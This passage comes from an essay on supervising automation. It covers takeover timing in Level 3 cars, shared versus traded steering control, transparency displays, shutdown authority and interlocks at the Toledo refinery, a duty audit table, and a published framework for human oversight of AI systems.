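At Level 3, the manufacturer can also design the car to request a takeover earlier. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review by Biondi and colleagues, which suggests that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. This is ten times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, probably because drivers can turn the wheel long before they recover full attention. At 120 km/h, a car travels 900 metres in 27 seconds, so it can give that much notice only if it has data about what lies that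 far ahead.

Earlier takeover requests are based on weaker evidence, so more of them will be unnecessary. A car could reduce this problem with two signals. The first would alert the driver to stop reading and look up because they may soon have to take over, and the second would require them to do so. If the first signal is wrong, the driver loses some reading time, whereas a needless takeover creates a risk of its own.

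### Sharing the steering wheel

Another way to keep drivers ready is to leave them some of the driving. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turn the steering wheel together. The driver feels which way the automation is pulling and can follow or resist. In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared the two in a driving simulator in Delft. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 drove along a two-lane road at 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. They could steer but not change their speed. Each did four short trips in each mode, and on every trip the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In traded control, a push on the wheel above a small threshold switched the automation off. The automation began to return once the push had stayed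 below the threshold for more than a second.

Drivers using shared control reacted sooner to the failure, by 1.33 standard deviations, and their strongest push on the wheel was weaker. Their minimum time to collision was also longer, by 0.35 standard deviations. This smaller difference is better evidence of a safety benefit, because the experimenters measured time to collision the same way in both modes but had to detect reactions differently in each.

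The result is encouraging but limited. Both modes were deliberately simple, and a traded-control system with a warning might have done better. Participants knew that the automation could fail, and it failed on every trip, each of which lasted less than two minutes. The experiment therefore cannot show whether shared control keeps a driver alert after months without a failure. Shared control also requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which removes much of what buyers of a hands-free system pay for.

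Participants felt highly responsible in both traded and shared control, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two modes. Their comments varied more. One saw their role as a supervisor's in traded control and a driver's in shared control. Another felt responsible even when not steering. One participant felt less responsible in traded control because they were physically disengaged from the wheel, while another felt less responsible in shared control when the wheel seemed to force a movement. This last participant also found it ambiguous to be able to intervene when the car might complete the manoeuvre anyway, and so felt only partly responsible.

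Participants' sense of control was also a poor guide to how well they could respond. They rated their control higher on trips where they had reacted more slowly to the failure. They felt that the car understood them better when there was less conflict at the wheel, although the automation followed a recorded path and did not adapt to them. A manufacturer that adjusted its steering to improve these ratings could therefore produce a car that was pleasant to drive but no easier to correct.

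### Showing what the automation is about to do

A display could mark every vehicle that the automation is responding to, so that the driver can see whether the car has detected a hazard. If a vehicle ahead were unmarked, the driver would know to brake. However, the driver would have to notice that the mark was missing, and a display low on the dashboard would draw the driver's eyes away from the road. Projecting the marks onto the windscreen would reduce the need to look away, but the driver could still fail to notice a missing mark.

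Researchers call a design *transparent* when it lets people see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. Overall, transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload when people were responding to the automation's proposals or supervising it. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the new information into the main display. Nine of the experiments were military, two were about cars and one was about nuclear power, so the evidence for control rooms and drivers is thin.

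People may also be able to feel what the automation is about to do. In *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024), ten people watched a cursor on a screen and had to identify which of three moving targets an operator was following with a joystick. The joystick set the cursor's speed, so the joystick's movements gave an earlier clue than the cursor's position.

| What the supervisor had | Correct share of the time | Average delay in spotting a change of target |
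|---|---|---|
| Cursor only | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Cursor, and sight of a moving joystick | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Cursor, and a hand resting on the moving joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

For accuracy, the only statistically significant difference was between seeing the joystick and feeling it. Some participants said that seeing the joystick distracted them, or that they ignored it. Information about what the automation is about to do can therefore interfere with the task if it arrives through a sense the task already uses. The effects are small, and a person played the role of the automation, but the same principle could apply to a steering wheel that turns before the car changes direction.

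### Changing authority

A company can protect the power to stop production by making it safer for employees to use. Suppose an unnecessary shutdown costs a company $2 million and an accident would cost $400 million. The company should want a shutdown whenever the chance of an accident is above about 0.5%. But if a reprimand for a needless shutdown seems to the operator a tenth as bad as the personal consequences of an accident, the operator will wait until the chance is about 9%. The company can bring the two thresholds closer by ruling out penalties for stops made in good faith, and by requiring a manager to justify continuing rather than the operator to justify stopping.

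This helps only operators who suspect they should stop, and the board operators at Toledo did not suspect it. Fixed shutdown limits, like those the refinery now has, can help whether or not operators suspect this.

When nobody can respond in time, an automatic device has to act. An interlock can close a valve in a second, however many alarms are sounding. But a faulty sensor can cause it to shut down a plant that is running safely, and after several false shutdowns the crew may want to bypass it. Engineers often fit three sensors and let any two trigger the device. If each sensor wrongly indicates danger 1% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of the three will do so together only about 0.03% of the time. This arrangement also misses fewer real dangers than a single sensor.

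That calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. Three gauges calibrated like the misleading one on Toledo's fuel gas drum would all have given the same wrong reading. An interlock therefore needs sensors that fail for different reasons, and somebody still has to decide in advance which conditions justify a shutdown.

Authority can also shift with the situation. In an *adaptive* system, the automation changes who does what. In an *adaptable* one, the person does, and in a *mixed-initiative* system either can. Saghafian and colleagues report the argument that such designs reduce mental load by making tasks easier to delegate, but their review of 12 articles gives no measurements of this benefit. Air traffic control already has an adaptable arrangement between people. When one controller's sector becomes too busy, a supervisor can split it and give part of the airspace to a colleague.

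Shifting authority can leave people unsure who is in control. Nobody is steering if a driver thinks the car is doing it after the automation has switched off, and the driver and the car may steer in different directions if the driver thinks the automation is off while it is still on. The Delft experiment's traded-control mode made both mistakes possible, because a driver who relaxed their grip for more than a second began to hand the steering back, perhaps without meaning to. Several participants said abrupt changes of control took effort to get used to and reduced their sense of control.

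A designer can make handovers clearer by requiring a deliberate action, such as pressing a button, and by confirming the change with a signal used for nothing else. Each confirmation takes time, though, so an emergency system may have to act first and inform the driver afterwards. A designer can also settle the allocation in advance. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes rules that Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed for weapons, which specify the kind of human control required for a given mission, place and method. One of their policies is "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the system to set operating limits. Level 3 systems that worked only in slow motorway traffic had similar limits. Fixed limits are easier to learn than a system that keeps adjusting, but they make the automation less useful.

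### Reducing the duty

The remaining approach, which researchers seldom recommend, is to stop expecting the supervisor to do what people do badly. In Cabrall and colleagues' survey of research on keeping supervisors attentive, fewer than about 5% of the studies recommended avoiding the supervisory role, perhaps because people who study supervisors usually take the role as given. About 70% or more recommended supporting people's thinking or making better use of their surroundings, and about half recommended training and selection, or reducing the amount of supervision.

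A minimal risk manoeuvre removes the driver's duty to act as the final safeguard. UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to begin one if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The car should then slow at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 95 km/h, it would travel 264 metres during the ten seconds and another 87 metres while braking to a stop at that rate. The automation therefore has to keep steering safely for almost 17 seconds after the request, and may still leave the car stationary in a traffic lane.

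A Level 4 vehicle goes further by giving its passenger no driving duty. This is an improvement only if the automation can do everything the driver was there to do. If the manufacturer had told the driver of the Ford in San Antonio that they no longer had to watch the road, it would have satisfied Flemisch and colleagues' rule for the driver. But the car would still not have braked for the Honda, and nobody would have been looking out for it.

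Moving responsibility to the firm has the same limit. Calvert counts designers and regulators among those who control an automated system from a distance, since their decisions shape how it behaves. They have the authority and the time to change an alarm system or a driver-monitoring rule, so it makes sense for them to have the duty as well. But a designer cannot close a valve at the moment it needs closing. Giving a driver legal immunity, as British law does, changes who answers for a crash but does not by itself make the crash less likely. It may do so indirectly, if a company that expects to pay for crashes builds a car that depends less on its driver.

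### Auditing a role

These remedies suggest a short audit for any supervisory job. The auditor lists each duty as an action, then asks whether the supervisor has the permission, information, time and practice to carry it out. The auditor first has to split up broad duties such as "keep the unit safe", because a supervisor may be able to do one part and not another.

The first example is the high-level alarm in Toledo's fuel gas drum.

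| Duty | Permission | Information | Time | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | Yes | Yes, marked high priority | **Missing:** 55 alarms in about seven minutes | Yes |
| Find the source of the liquid | Yes | **Missing:** a misleading gauge and no clear instructions | **Missing:** no uninterrupted minutes | **Missing:** no simulator, and the crew had not effectively learned of the 2019 overflow |
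| Close the naphtha valve | Yes | **Missing** until someone finds the source | Yes, from the console | Yes |
| Shut down if the source stays unknown | Yes | **Missing:** no clear limit for stopping | Yes, if the decision comes early | **Missing:** operators learned to handle upsets during real ones |

The permission column has no gaps, so giving the operators more authority would not have helped. An automatic interlock would have removed the need for the first three duties in this case, and a fixed shutdown limit would have filled the most important gap in the fourth.

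The second example is a Level 3 car travelling at 95 km/h. It gives a reading driver ten seconds' notice of roadworks.

| Duty | Permission | Information | Time | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Yes | Yes, a sound and a message | Yes | Yes |
| Work out the reason and find nearby vehicles | Yes | **Missing** unless the display gives the reason | Doubtful | **Missing:** an ordinary licence does not cover takeovers |
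| Brake or change lane | Yes | Depends on the previous step | Doubtful | Yes for ordinary driving, **missing** for taking over suddenly |
| Notice an obvious problem without a request, as German law requires | Yes | **Missing** while the driver is reading | **Missing** | **Missing** |

Figures can be used to check "doubtful" here. If the driver needs the six-second buffer that Liang and colleagues calculated, a ten-second budget leaves four seconds to respond. An average driver can respond in that time, but on the lognormal assumption used earlier, about half of the older readers in Li and colleagues' experiment would take longer. The last row has the most gaps, and no display or training course would fill them while the driver is reading. Either the driver has to keep looking up or the car has to detect those problems itself.

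Where a supervisor lacks the authority or ability that a duty requires, the company can supply it, remove the duty or decide not to run the system in those conditions. An audit should assume an operator who is tired late in a shift and a driver who reacts slowly, because a role that only an alert person can perform will fail when that person is not alert. The Toledo example is easier than a real audit because everyone now knows which valve mattered.

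### A framework for overseeing AI systems

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a much fuller audit of this kind for AI systems. Its template has one part for the task the AI performs and another for the people who oversee it. For each part, the user describes the technology, the people's skills, authority and responsibilities, and the organisation around them. The user then describes how overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene.

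Much of this matches the four columns. On information, Gaube and colleagues ask whether a signal is available, whether overseers can detect it and whether they interpret it correctly. At Toledo, the drum's alarm was available but hard to detect among the others, while the stuck gauge was easy to see but hard to interpret. "Oversight capability" covers both permission and practice, along with willingness to act and coordination between overseers. A fifth heading, "intervention feasibility", covers the cost, effort and risk of stepping in, including the production losses that can discourage an operator from stopping a plant.

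The framework also covers people other than the operator on shift. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from *systemic* oversight, in which technical staff look for patterns over days or weeks and redesign the system, and from *compliance* oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. An operator who cannot fix a badly designed alarm can pass the problem to people who can, whereas the short audit would only record a gap for that operator.

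The short audit is stricter about time than the template. The template records how often monitoring takes place and what kind of intervention follows, but it has no separate line for comparing the time available with the time a person needs. A company could complete the template for a takeover system without discovering that slower drivers have too little time.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The air traffic example showed a similar risk between controllers and their supervisors, and a risk of overwork. These trials show that the template can expose problems when experts, including its designers, fill it in. Nobody has yet compared organisations that use it with organisations that don't, so its effect on accidents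 is unknown.
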